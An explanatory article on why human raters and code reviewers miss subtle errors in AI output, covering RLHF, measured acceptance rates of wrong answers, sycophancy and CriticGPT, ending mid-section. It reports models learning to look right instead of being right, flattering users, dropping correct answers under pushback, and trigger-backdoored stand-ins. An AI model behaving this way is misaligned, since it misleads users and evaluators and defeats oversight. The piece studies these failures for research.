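# Why human evaluators miss subtle errors in AI answers and code

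## What does it mean for a human check to fail?

A human check fails when an evaluator accepts a wrong output from a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants. An evaluator is anyone who judges a model's answers or code, whether a paid rater, a code reviewer, a specialist or an ordinary user. Developers use evaluators' judgments to train new models and to help decide what to release, and users rely on their own judgment each time they act on an answer.

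*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes such a case. A college student with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a model-written program solved an algorithmic puzzle. The student wrote four test cases (inputs with a known right output), saw the program pass all four, and marked it correct with complete confidence. The program passed only 26.8% of the tests in the puzzle's full suite. The puzzle came from APPS, a public benchmark with an average of 34 tests per problem, written by people without time pressure. The student does not seem to have been careless, since evaluators in a pilot had written an average of only 2.4 tests per program.

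### Who checks, and what for

Much of the checking happens before the public sees a model. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that paid professional raters produce the preference data behind the most popular models. Their working conditions vary a great deal. Bloomberg found in 2023 that raters of Google's Bard chatbot sometimes had as little as three minutes for an answer (cited in Popular Science, *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*). Two years later, a rater on Google's Gemini models told the Guardian that her time per task had shrunk from 30 minutes to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words, sometimes more (quoted in casilli.fr, *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, 2025).

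Sometimes evaluators are not asked to verify that an answer is correct. Fortune (2023) quoted Google's guidelines for judging how helpful an answer was: "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." The guidelines gave the example of an answer about Michael Jackson that dated the film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988, an error that Google classed as minor. A rater could therefore follow the instructions and still approve an answer with the wrong date.

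Code reviewers decide whether a program is fit to use, and they usually get more time. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, an OpenAI study by McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), the contractors who reviewed code took a median of about fifty minutes per example and reported a median of five years' Python experience.

Users and in-house experts check a model later, around its release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company has its own specialists try each new model by hand, then shows it to a small group of users and tracks their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage. In April 2025, some specialists felt that an updated version of GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, behaved slightly off, but the users liked it. OpenAI followed the users' feedback and released the update, then had to withdraw it within days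 because it flattered people and validated their doubts and anger.

### How ratings become training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses ratings to change a model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. That version starts with a model that can already follow instructions, and then has three steps.

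First, people rate outputs. OpenAI used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors, then asked them to rank four to nine answers to the same prompt by preference. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons.

Second, another model, the reward model, learns to predict those rankings. It takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, *r*. Training adjusts the numbers until the gap between two answers matches the odds that a person prefers one to the other:

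$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Two answers with equal scores have an even chance of being preferred. If the scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring answer has a 73% chance, and if they differ by 2, it has an 88% chance. The formula has no term for whether an answer is true, so truth affects the result only to the extent that it influenced the raters.

Third, the original model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model stands in for the raters because asking a person about every answer would cost too much. Its score is a proxy reward, which training maximises in place of the quality the developers want. Ouyang and colleagues also added a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, to limit how much training could exploit flaws in the score.

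Correctness can be lost at several points in this chain. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The reward model predicted the preferences of raters it had learned from with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other raters with 69.6%. Rankings are also relative, and Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often incorrect but better than the others shown. During training, OpenAI's contractors put helpfulness to the user first, and they were told to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations.

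RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. For tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer, developers also train directly on the result. They still use human preferences mainly for style and for qualities that are hard to quantify.

### How a study knows that the person was wrong

To count evaluators' mistakes, researchers need a more reliable verdict than the evaluators' own. They call the best one available "ground truth", and they get it in a few ways.

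For code, ground truth usually comes from a full test suite. Wen and colleagues counted a program as correct only if it passed every APPS test for its problem. A suite can still miss a fault that none of its inputs triggers, so it tends to err by counting faulty programs as correct.

For questions about a text, a panel can determine the correct answer. Wen and colleagues took their questions and answers from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of some 5,000 tokens (several thousand words), where three to five people without a time limit had chosen the right answer. The evaluators in the study had three minutes. Because the panel supplied the ground truth, every error in the study is one that people can find given enough time. Such a study can measure errors caused by haste and inattention, but not errors that the panel would also have missed.

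A third source is the inserted bug, an error that someone puts into code on purpose. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to add bugs to ChatGPT's answers and to describe each one as if they had caught it in review, so the researchers know what a reviewer should find. To keep the bugs subtle, they asked the contractors to confirm that an AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. But the inserted bugs were harder to spot and more severe on average than those that models make unprompted. The study's comparison set of natural bugs has the opposite bias, since it contains only errors that a rater had already caught.

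Tests that use planted errors can make correct flags look like false alarms, because an answer without the planted error may contain a different one. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tested AI judges on answers that were supposed to be based on source documents. The judges sometimes flagged answers that had avoided the planted false claim, which looked like false alarms. Human reviewers checked 25 of these and found no genuine false alarms. Twenty-two answers contained another error, two had the wrong label, and one was unclear.

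Agreement between evaluators is weak evidence that an answer is correct, because two people can miss the same error. McAleese and colleagues studied ChatGPT answers that one contractor had rated "flawless". A second contractor working alone gave a substantially lower rating only 6% of the time, while contractors who saw a critique from an AI model did so 24% of the time. The comparison is rough because the second group saw only answers that the model had flagged.

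### Measuring the mistakes

When we know which outputs are correct, we can measure two kinds of evaluator error. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that the evaluator accepts as correct. The false negative rate is the share of correct outputs that the evaluator rejects. The overall error rate is the share of all outputs that the evaluator misjudges in either way. In *EduPanel* (2026), education experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. They caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings, so their false positive rate was 56% and their false negative rate was 10%.

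Small choices in measurement change these numbers. Wen and colleagues asked evaluators to rate their confidence on a five-level scale and counted only ratings above 50% as approval, so an evaluator who chose "unsure" on a wrong program was scored as correct.

The terms also change meaning between fields. Many engineers use "false positive" for a checker's alarm over a good output, the reverse of the usage above. Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026) use it that way in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, for the automated judges that monitor an AI product for schools. Before they reworked the system, only 0.6% of its alarms were for real failures.

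None of these rates gives the figure that matters most to somebody who relies on approved work: how much of it is wrong. That also depends on how often the model is right in the first place. An illustration with made-up round numbers makes the point. Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, 900 of them correct. The evaluator approves 95% of the correct ones, which is 855, and 30% of the 100 wrong ones, which is 30. Of 885 approved outputs, 30 are wrong, or 3.4%. If the false positive rate rises to 48%, the count becomes 48 wrong in 903, or 5.3%. (The rates of 30% and 48% are close to what Wen and colleagues measured on programs before and after RLHF.)

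On a harder task, the model might get only 5% of 1,000 outputs right. With a false positive rate of 40%, the evaluator would approve 380 of the 950 wrong outputs and 47 or 48 of the 50 correct ones, so about 89% of the approved outputs would be wrong.

| Illustration (1,000 outputs, 95% of correct ones approved) | False positive rate | Approved | Approved but wrong | Wrong share of approved | Overall error rate |
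|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task, 90% correct | 30% | 885 | 30 | 3.4% | 7.5% |
| Easy task, 90% correct | 48% | 903 | 48 | 5.3% | 9.3% |
| Hard task, 5% correct | 30% | about 333 | 285 | 86% | 29% |
| Hard task, 5% correct | 40% | about 428 | 380 | 89% | 38% |

The two rows with a 30% false positive rate describe the same evaluator, who is equally good at spotting errors in both. This person's approval is fairly reliable on the easy task, but on the hard one six out of seven approvals are wrong. At these rates, half of what the evaluator approves is wrong once the model's success rate falls to about 24%.

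If the model were right 99% of the time, only 10 of about 950 approved outputs, or 1%, would be wrong even if the evaluator missed every error. A more capable model can therefore lower the share of errors in approved work even as its remaining errors become harder to spot.

Much of this doesn't show up in the overall error rate. On the easy task, someone who approved everything unread would be wrong 10% of the time, not much more than the careful evaluator's 7.5%. On the hard task, someone who rejected everything would be wrong only 5% of the time, far less often than the careful evaluator.

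### Missed errors, trained-in persuasiveness and concealment

A wrong output that gets approved can have quite different histories, and discussions of AI oversight often run them together.

In the simplest kind of failure, the model makes a mistake and the evaluator misses it, even though training did not reward that mistake for looking right. Fluent writing is enough to cause this. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators skimmed for key terms and gave mostly positive scores to well-written answers, even when the content was contradictory or out of date.

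If raters reward answers that look right, training can unintentionally make a model better at looking right without making it right more often. Wen and colleagues call this trained-in persuasiveness "U-Sophistry", for unintended sophistry. The GPT-4o update was a similar case, in which the model became more agreeable rather than better at looking right. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

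The program that passed the student's four tests probably belongs in this category, because the model that wrote it was rewarded in training for passing the two simplest tests in the suite. But nobody could tell that from the program alone, since a program with an ordinary mistake can also pass four tests by chance. The only way to distinguish the two is to compare how often evaluators approve wrong outputs before and after training.

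Deliberate concealment would mean that a model in some sense registers that its output is wrong and shapes it to escape notice. Outputs alone cannot show whether this has happened. Ouyang and colleagues faced the same problem when they wanted to measure honesty, which would have required comparing what the model stated with what it believed. They had no access to its beliefs, so they measured truthfulness instead. Other researchers build stand-ins, for example by training a model to write flawed code whenever a trigger appears in the prompt, but it is unclear how far findings from these carry over to other models. A detector that reads a model's internal activity worked almost perfectly on one stand-in but did little better than chance on the RLHF-trained model of Wen and colleagues.

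Most experiments that count evaluators' mistakes therefore study missed errors and persuasiveness learned in training, which can be measured with only ground truth and a record of what people approved.

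## How often do people accept wrong answers from AI?

Estimates of how many wrong AI answers people accept range from about one in ten to more than nine in ten. They vary so widely because the experiments differ in who read the answers, what the answers were about and whether the readers could look anything up.

### ChatGPT against Stack Overflow

One of the first measurements came from a study of programmers, *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023). The researchers took 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, and put them to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Two of the researchers compared the replies with the accepted human answers, official documentation and tutorials, and found incorrect information in 52% of the replies.

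The researchers then gave twelve programmers, eleven of them students, 20 minutes each to work through eight questions. Each question came with two identically formatted answers, one by ChatGPT and one by a person. ChatGPT was wrong on five of the eight. The participants could search the web and run code, but they could not look the question up on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT about it. On average they got through five questions, and they failed to recognise 39% of the incorrect answers.

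Participants did notice that ChatGPT's answers were worse. On a five-point scale, they rated the human answers 4.4 for correctness and ChatGPT's 3.2, and they preferred the human answer 65% of the time. Of the ChatGPT answers they preferred, 77% were wrong. Five in eight of the ChatGPT answers were wrong overall, so someone picking among them at random would have picked a wrong one about 63% of the time. The difference between 77% and 63% is small for a sample of 56 rated pairs.

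In interviews afterwards, seven of the twelve said ChatGPT's logical, comprehensive and readable explanations had convinced them, and six blamed their own lack of expertise. But knowing the topic had no significant relationship with overlooking errors, although twelve people are too few to rule out a modest benefit from expertise.

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 models from three families, including OpenAI's GPT series up to GPT-4, on additions, anagrams, geography, science questions and text-editing tasks. They sorted every response as correct, incorrect or avoidant, meaning that the model declined or gave no real answer. Early models avoided many questions. Larger models, and models trained further on instructions or human feedback, were right more often, but they also gave plausible wrong answers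 much more often instead of avoiding the question. People who judged the outputs frequently overlooked errors on difficult questions.

The models made mistakes at every level of difficulty, including on easy questions, and people did not reliably catch them at any level. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a user who has watched a model add 50-digit numbers correctly. That user will not think to check its answer to "Add 3913 and 92", which such a model can get wrong. In a statement from the Polytechnic University of Valencia (UPV), Schellaert concluded that supervision by users is not the solution, because people rely too much on the models.

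All of these models are old now. A follow-up document by Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues lists dozens of similar failures in OpenAI's o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, all released in 2024. They call these examples anecdotal, and the list doesn't show how many of the errors a reader would miss. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-3.5, so 52% is not a reliable estimate of a current chatbot's error rate. The 39% is different because it depends on the readers as well as the model.

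### Readers without special knowledge

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people can tell right answers from wrong ones when they have little besides the text to go on. They showed 301 adults in the United States 40 questions each, along with an AI model's answers, and asked for the probability that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia. The models were right on 50% to 63% of the questions. Participants earned $8 or $5, at about $12 an hour, which implies a minute or less per question.

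The researchers scored participants by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUC of 0.5 is a coin flip and 1 is perfect. When shown ordinary explanations, participants scored between 0.59 and 0.60, while the probabilities that the models internally assigned to their own answers scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The probabilities therefore contained information that could have warned participants, but the explanations did not convey it.

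On the exam questions, participants also had to choose an answer themselves. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they did slightly worse than the model did, getting 33% of those questions right compared with its 39%.

Lay people did much better with everyday medical advice. In August 2025, Denecke and Gabarron showed 115 adults, most of them in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, 15 short chatbot exchanges about chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn and a child with a high fever (*But it sounded confident*, 2026). Five of the exchanges contained bad advice. Participants accepted the bad advice as accurate 23% of the time overall, ranging from 11% for heartburn to 27% for chest pain and 36% for the headache. They rejected it 58% of the time and were otherwise neutral. They accepted the good advice 75% of the time. Age, confidence in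 understanding health information and earlier use of chatbots for medical questions made no significant difference.

Prior knowledge may explain part of the gap between these results. Most adults know something about heartburn and fevers, but fewer know which quantity two carts share after they collide and stick together. The medical test may also have been easier. Denecke and Gabarron had an AI system write bad advice on purpose, and its errors may have been more blatant than a chatbot's unintended mistakes. They also decided what was accurate themselves, without a clinician. However, *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* cites an MIT study whose participants often trusted AI recommendations more than those of human clinicians, even when the AI was demonstrably wrong.

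### What makes a wrong answer convincing

The effect of a confident tone has the best experimental support. Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin their explanations with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and spread the versions evenly across questions and participants. The more certain the wording, the more confident people were in the answer, for all three models and both kinds of question.

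In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested the effect of tone using a task closer to the work of paid raters. They had five language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, sometimes with a hidden instruction to be cautious or authoritative. Crowdworkers then marked whether each text contained a factual error. The researchers carefully checked about 300 of the outputs themselves to estimate the true error rate.

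| Hidden instruction | Outputs with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | Outputs with a factual error, according to the researchers | Share of errors that crowdworkers missed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% | 43% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 79% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 91% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. It assumes that every error the crowdworkers marked was real, so the true shares could be higher. But the researchers merged several crowdworkers' marks by majority, and an individual may have noticed an error that the combined verdict left out. The crowdworkers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 for each pair of texts, at a median of over £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes on a pair.

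The instruction changed more than the tone of the models' texts. The cautious ones also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. Crowdworkers still marked the most errors in the group that actually had the fewest errors, which is hard to explain unless tone affected their judgment.

Denecke and Gabarron found that tone had little effect, but they did not vary tone independently of accuracy and disclaimers. Their participants also tended to find the chatbot confident even when its wording was tentative. Their result is therefore weak evidence against the other two results.

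Length also raises confidence. Steyvers and colleagues tested this directly by comparing long explanations, short explanations, and answers given with only a statement of confidence. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. People trusted the short explanations more than the bare answers, and the long ones more still, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare answers). The longer versions also contained more reasoning, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of word count from the impression of careful thought. Hosking and colleagues found that raters preferred longer texts until repetition became a problem, but that is only a correlation.

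Most researchers suspect that fluent writing leads people to accept wrong answers, but few have isolated its effect. Programmers in the Stack Overflow study cited fluency in interviews, and it seems to have misled the evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure*, but neither study compared the same claims in good and bad prose. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent language makes doctors defer more, but none of the studies it identified tested this directly. Hosking and colleagues varied how complex the language was. Crowdworkers marked about as many factual errors in complex texts as in simple ones, so complex language alone does not seem to have misled them.

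A related result suggests that people judge an answer as a whole before they judge its facts. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers a text that a model had written for a different request. The raters marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors in it, although they had been told to judge facts regardless of the request. If their bad overall impression caused this, a good impression may well lead people to miss factual errors.

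Apparent citations are the least studied of these cues. Kabir and colleagues found that ChatGPT's factual errors included links to nonexistent pages, but they did not test whether such links made an answer more believable. The closest evidence comes from *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), in which people judged claims with AI explanations, retrieved passages or both. Those who saw passages were more confident than those who saw only an explanation, whether they judged correctly or not. But these readers saw actual source text, which is different from seeing a reference and not opening it.

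### Answers that agree with the reader

An answer can also convince people because it matches what they already think. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this in Anthropic's data on human preferences. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as being truthful or matching the user's views, and estimated how well each feature predicted which answer people chose. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. However, no single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and truthful answers also had an advantage. These are correlations, and they depend on GPT-4's labels.

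Sharma and colleagues also collected 266 common misconceptions and paired an answer correcting each one with an answer endorsing it. To make the false answers persuasive, they generated 4,096 versions of each and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Five crowdworkers without internet access then chose between the two answers. They usually preferred the truthful answer, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false.

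People tended to pass this test even though it was hard. But the crowdworkers did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so the experiment shows that people sometimes prefer a convincing falsehood even when they don't already believe it. It does not show how much people enjoy having their own views confirmed.

In experiments reported in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people who talked with agreeable models became more certain and more extreme in their views. They rated the agreeable answers higher in quality, were more willing to use the models again and considered them less biased.

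*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), the newest analysis of preference data, found that people's preference for validating answers is smaller than it first seemed. It examined three datasets and accounted for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the effect varied between datasets. The margins were often largest where agreement was appropriate, so some of the apparent taste for flattery is a preference for answers that rightly agree. Even a small preference can matter once developers train on it.

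Asking an agreeable model whether it is sure is also an unreliable way to check its answer. When Sharma and colleagues challenged correct answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3, a 2023 model, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* cites a 2025 measurement on medical and mathematical questions, in which models switched from a correct to an incorrect answer in 14.7% of cases after the user disagreed.

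### What expertise buys

Experienced people accept fewer wrong AI answers, but they still accept some. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The share fell from 81% to 25% for moderately experienced readers and from 82% to 46% for very experienced ones. The radiologists deferred to a suggested category that came with no persuasive prose, so the experiment did not measure the effect of such prose.

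Other trials with health professionals have found similar results. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated diagnostic study of 223 professionals. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision about ten times as likely, while wrong advice reduced accuracy significantly below the baseline. Researchers call it over-reliance when people accept wrong advice in cases they would have judged correctly without it. Junior trainees and non-specialists accept wrong advice more often, and people defer more to AI when its output is harder to check.

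People who doubt an AI's answer may still be misled by it. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), physicians tried to diagnose rare blood diseases, then tried again after seeing a language model's response. When that response was biased, their second answers often stayed the same or got worse, and showing them the model's reasoning before a third attempt did not help. They tended to rate the biased responses as neutral or bad, so many seem to have sensed a problem but been unable to fix it. The size of the effect is very uncertain, since the confidence interval for the main odds ratio runs from 6 to almost 5,900.

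The most encouraging result is from the 2026 randomised trial *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, which found that general cardiologists caught most fabrications by AMIE, a medical language model from Google, and made fewer errors overall with its help. The cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of its responses, a figure that can only include those they noticed. They often called the fabrications mild, such as an assumption about the patient's sex. They also found that AMIE corrected itself when they asked about a fabrication. This is useful but does not show that it can tell a right answer from a wrong one, since Claude 1.3 apologised for correct answers too.

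The difference between the two groups of doctors may be due to their knowledge of the particular subject. Cardiologists reading about heart disease can check a claim against what they know, which a physician facing a rare blood disease often can't do. *Evaluating language models for mathematics through interactions*, a 2024 study, found the same weakness outside medicine. Its participants sometimes rated a wrong solution as completely correct after saying they had little confidence in solving the problem themselves. The study gives examples but no overall rate.

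Experts can also err by ignoring good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians had 60 minutes for up to six written cases. The median score was 76% for physicians who could consult a language model and 74% for those with only conventional resources. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the conventional-resources group. The physicians with access to the model evidently adopted little of what it got right, whereas the lay people answering exam questions followed AI advice four times out of five.

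### What time buys

There is much less evidence on how time affects whether people catch errors. Kabir and colleagues gave everyone the same 20 minutes, and participants in the studies by Steyvers and colleagues and Hosking and colleagues seem to have spent one to three minutes per item. None of these studies can show what the same people would have caught with more time.

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* compared the time people took with their accuracy and found almost no relationship overall (a correlation of 0.099). Among people who saw only an AI explanation, the correlation was -0.539, so slower judgments tended to be less accurate. People presumably slow down when a claim is difficult, so this doesn't show that taking more time is useless or harmful. Still, rereading a persuasive explanation may do little good if the reader has nothing to compare it with.

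When the models had no special instructions, Hosking and colleagues found factual errors in about five times as large a share of the texts as crowdworkers did. This hints at how much more careful checking can find, but the researchers differed from the crowdworkers in time, motivation and expertise. Isolating the effect of time would require giving similar readers the same answers and varying only how long they have to check them.

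## How often do code reviewers miss bugs?

In a code review, one programmer reads another's change before it becomes part of a shared program. Reviewers have advantages that people reading a chatbot's answer often lack. They can run the code, look up unfamiliar functions and send the work back with questions. They still miss many bugs, and did so before AI wrote any of the code.

### Reviewing code that people wrote

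Researchers can measure how often reviewers miss bugs by giving them code with known flaws. In a 2013 experiment, 30 hired developers manually reviewed a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can exploit) of three common kinds. None of the developers found all seven, and more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more that did not exist, so some of them may have scored well partly because they were more willing to report possible flaws.

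In a larger test, described in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 people, 105 of them with at least three years of professional experience, to review a Java change of about 140 lines to a system that manages employees' vacations. The researchers had planted one of two vulnerabilities in the change. Some reviewers saw code that copied whatever a user typed as an employee ID straight into a database command. An attacker could type part of a command instead of an ID and change what the database did, a textbook attack called SQL injection. Other reviewers saw code that calculated the price of extra vacation days without checking that the number of days was positive, so an employee who asked to buy minus ten days would have received money.

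Both flaws come from trusting user input, and reviewers could find either one from the code they were shown. They were much better at spotting the flaw that allows the textbook attack.

The reviewers did not know at first that the study was about security. After the first review, the researchers told them that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let them look again. Many of those who had missed it then found it, but 60 of all participants (41%) still did not.

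The people the warning helped evidently could recognise the flaw but had not been looking for it. Most of the remaining 60 probably did not know what to look for, although some may not have tried very hard in an online experiment. Clearer instructions could help the first group but would do little for the second.

Neither experiment gives a general miss rate for code review. Both tested reviewers on security flaws, which are only part of what reviewers look for, and in real projects several people may read a change that has also been through automated tests.

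### OpenAI's contractors and CriticGPT

In June 2024, OpenAI published *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4*, which compared human and AI reviewers on the same bugs. According to the paper, as ChatGPT improved, its mistakes became more subtle and the paid raters who judged its answers for RLHF had more trouble spotting them. OpenAI therefore trained CriticGPT, a critic model based on GPT-4 that points out errors in an output to help a person judge it.

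McAleese and colleagues give an example of a bug that contractors inserted into ChatGPT's Python code. The function should return a list of *n* empty lists, and the original code created each inner list separately. The altered version used `[[]] * n`, which looks equivalent but repeats the same inner list *n* times. The printed result looks correct, and the bug appears only when an item added to one list shows up in all of them.

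An AI critic had to miss each bug at least once in three attempts, though OpenAI did not enforce this rule strictly. The rule selected bugs that were hard for models, so it probably put the models at a disadvantage in the comparison with people.

Other contractors from the pool that rates answers for ChatGPT's training then reviewed the code and wrote a critique, spending a median of fifty minutes on each example. They could run the code and consult reference manuals. They declined only 4% of tasks, typically because the text was not in English or the example was broken.

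Another contractor scored the critiques, comparing four at once without knowing who or what had written each one. This contractor had a description of the planted bug and rated, on a seven-point scale, whether each critique pointed it out. A reviewer who noticed the bug but did not write it down therefore counted as having missed it.

Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT, which had no special training as a critic, caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues showed the catch rates in a bar chart without exact figures, but they did report how often contractors preferred each kind of critique. On code with inserted bugs, contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. The lead was smaller on natural bugs, the ones a rater had already caught in ChatGPT's answers, where contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques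 63% of the time.

The human result also depends on who the reviewers were. McAleese and colleagues think some people could surely outperform their models, and they claim only that their contractors are representative of the experienced people OpenAI used to train ChatGPT and CriticGPT.

### Why the contractors missed so much

McAleese and colleagues read the human critiques to find out why they fell short and listed three reasons in order of importance. Contractors without AI help made fewer comments. They sometimes lacked knowledge that the code required, such as how a particular Python library works. Some of the inserted bugs were also hard to find.

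The answers in the critics' training data averaged some 300 to 400 tokens, perhaps a few dozen lines of code, so fifty minutes should have been enough to read every line several times. But the chance of catching a bug rose with the number of claims a critique made, and a reviewer who writes down only what seems certain will leave out correct suspicions. The developers who reviewed the web application in 2013 showed a similar pattern.

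The models caught more bugs than the human reviewers, but their critiques also contained many more invented bugs and nitpicks (small, unhelpful complaints). CriticGPT produced fewer of both than ChatGPT. In one published example, ChatGPT had written a function that should open files only inside a folder called "/safedir". The function checked whether the file's path began with those characters, so it would also accept a path into a folder called "/safedir2". CriticGPT caught this bug but overstated the severity of other issues in the same code.

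OpenAI could adjust the balance between catches and false alarms after training. A search procedure generated 28 candidate critiques for each answer and picked the one with the highest score:

$$\text{score} = r + \lambda h$$

Here *r* is the reward model's rating of the critique, *h* is the number of passages it highlights as faulty, and λ is a bonus for each highlight. A larger bonus favours longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also report more problems that aren't there. McAleese and colleagues did not know which bonus size would produce the best training data, and they considered it too expensive to repeat all the data collection and training for each one.

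### People working with the critic

Some contractors received CriticGPT's comments as a draft to edit. They often left comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often reworded them or added their own.

Contractors assisted by CriticGPT wrote substantially more comprehensive critiques than contractors working alone, leaving out fewer clear and severe problems. Their critiques were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own, but they included fewer invented bugs and nitpicks. It seems that the model found most of the bugs and the contractors mainly removed bad comments.

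On natural bugs, contractors compared the resulting critiques in pairs:

| Critique | Compared with | How often contractors preferred the first | 69% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT alone | Contractor alone | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
| Contractor with CriticGPT | Contractor alone | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% |
| CriticGPT alone | ChatGPT alone | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |

OpenAI's announcement describes the second row as people with CriticGPT outperforming people without it 60% of the time. The figure measures how often a third person preferred the review written with CriticGPT, with ties counted as half, so it would be 50% if CriticGPT made no difference. It is not the share of bugs caught. The first two rows are too close to show that the people comparing critiques preferred those from a contractor working with CriticGPT to those from CriticGPT alone.

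Help can mislead as well. OpenAI acknowledges that its trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing a bug that the model had invented.

A better critique does not necessarily lead to a more accurate verdict. McAleese and colleagues took hard programming competition problems and sampled solutions from GPT-4 until they had one that passed the tests and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the passing solution without running any code. They became less accurate as the problems got harder, and seeing critiques made no significant difference to their accuracy. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the comparison was lopsided, because GPT-4 had many attempts at each problem but the critic had one attempt at finding the fault. The critic was also an early version without the search procedure.

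### Errors in "flawless" answers

Among answers that one contractor had rated "flawless", a second contractor substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases with a critique and 6% without. This comparison needs care because the critique group included only answers that the critic had flagged.

How much the critic helped depends on the share of answers it flagged, which McAleese and colleagues don't report in their account of the test. If it flagged a quarter, then 24% of that quarter is 6% of all the answers, and the critic would have found no more than a second contractor working alone, though with a quarter of the reading. If it flagged every answer, it would have found four times as many as the second contractor.

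A lowered rating also doesn't prove there was an error. The test's only ground truth was the second contractor's opinion, and someone who has read a critique may believe it too easily. The people who saw no critique may have been too lenient because nothing prompted them to doubt the answer.

The better-supported finding is that CriticGPT pointed out hundreds of problems that one contractor had missed and another considered serious after reading about them. Most of these answers were not code, so this is stronger evidence about rating in general than about code review.

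CriticGPT's task was also easier than a code reviewer's at a software company. It was given short snippets, never changes across several files, and the bugs inserted into them could each be described in one place, whereas real bugs are sometimes spread over many lines. OpenAI later called the approach unsuitable for practical use, and its newer code reviewer can search a whole repository (a project's full collection of code) and run programs.

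### Judging assertions

McAleese and colleagues looked at what reviewers wrote about buggy code, but did not measure how often the same reviewers would reject correct code. Without both rates, it is hard to distinguish a poor reviewer from a cautious one. An experiment from July 2026 measured both rates.

The experiment concerned assertions, which are lines of code that stop the program with an error if a stated condition is false, for instance that a list of results is in order. Some researchers have proposed that programmers review AI-written assertions about what a program does, because the assertions are much shorter than the program. That would be safe only if people could tell right assertions from wrong ones.

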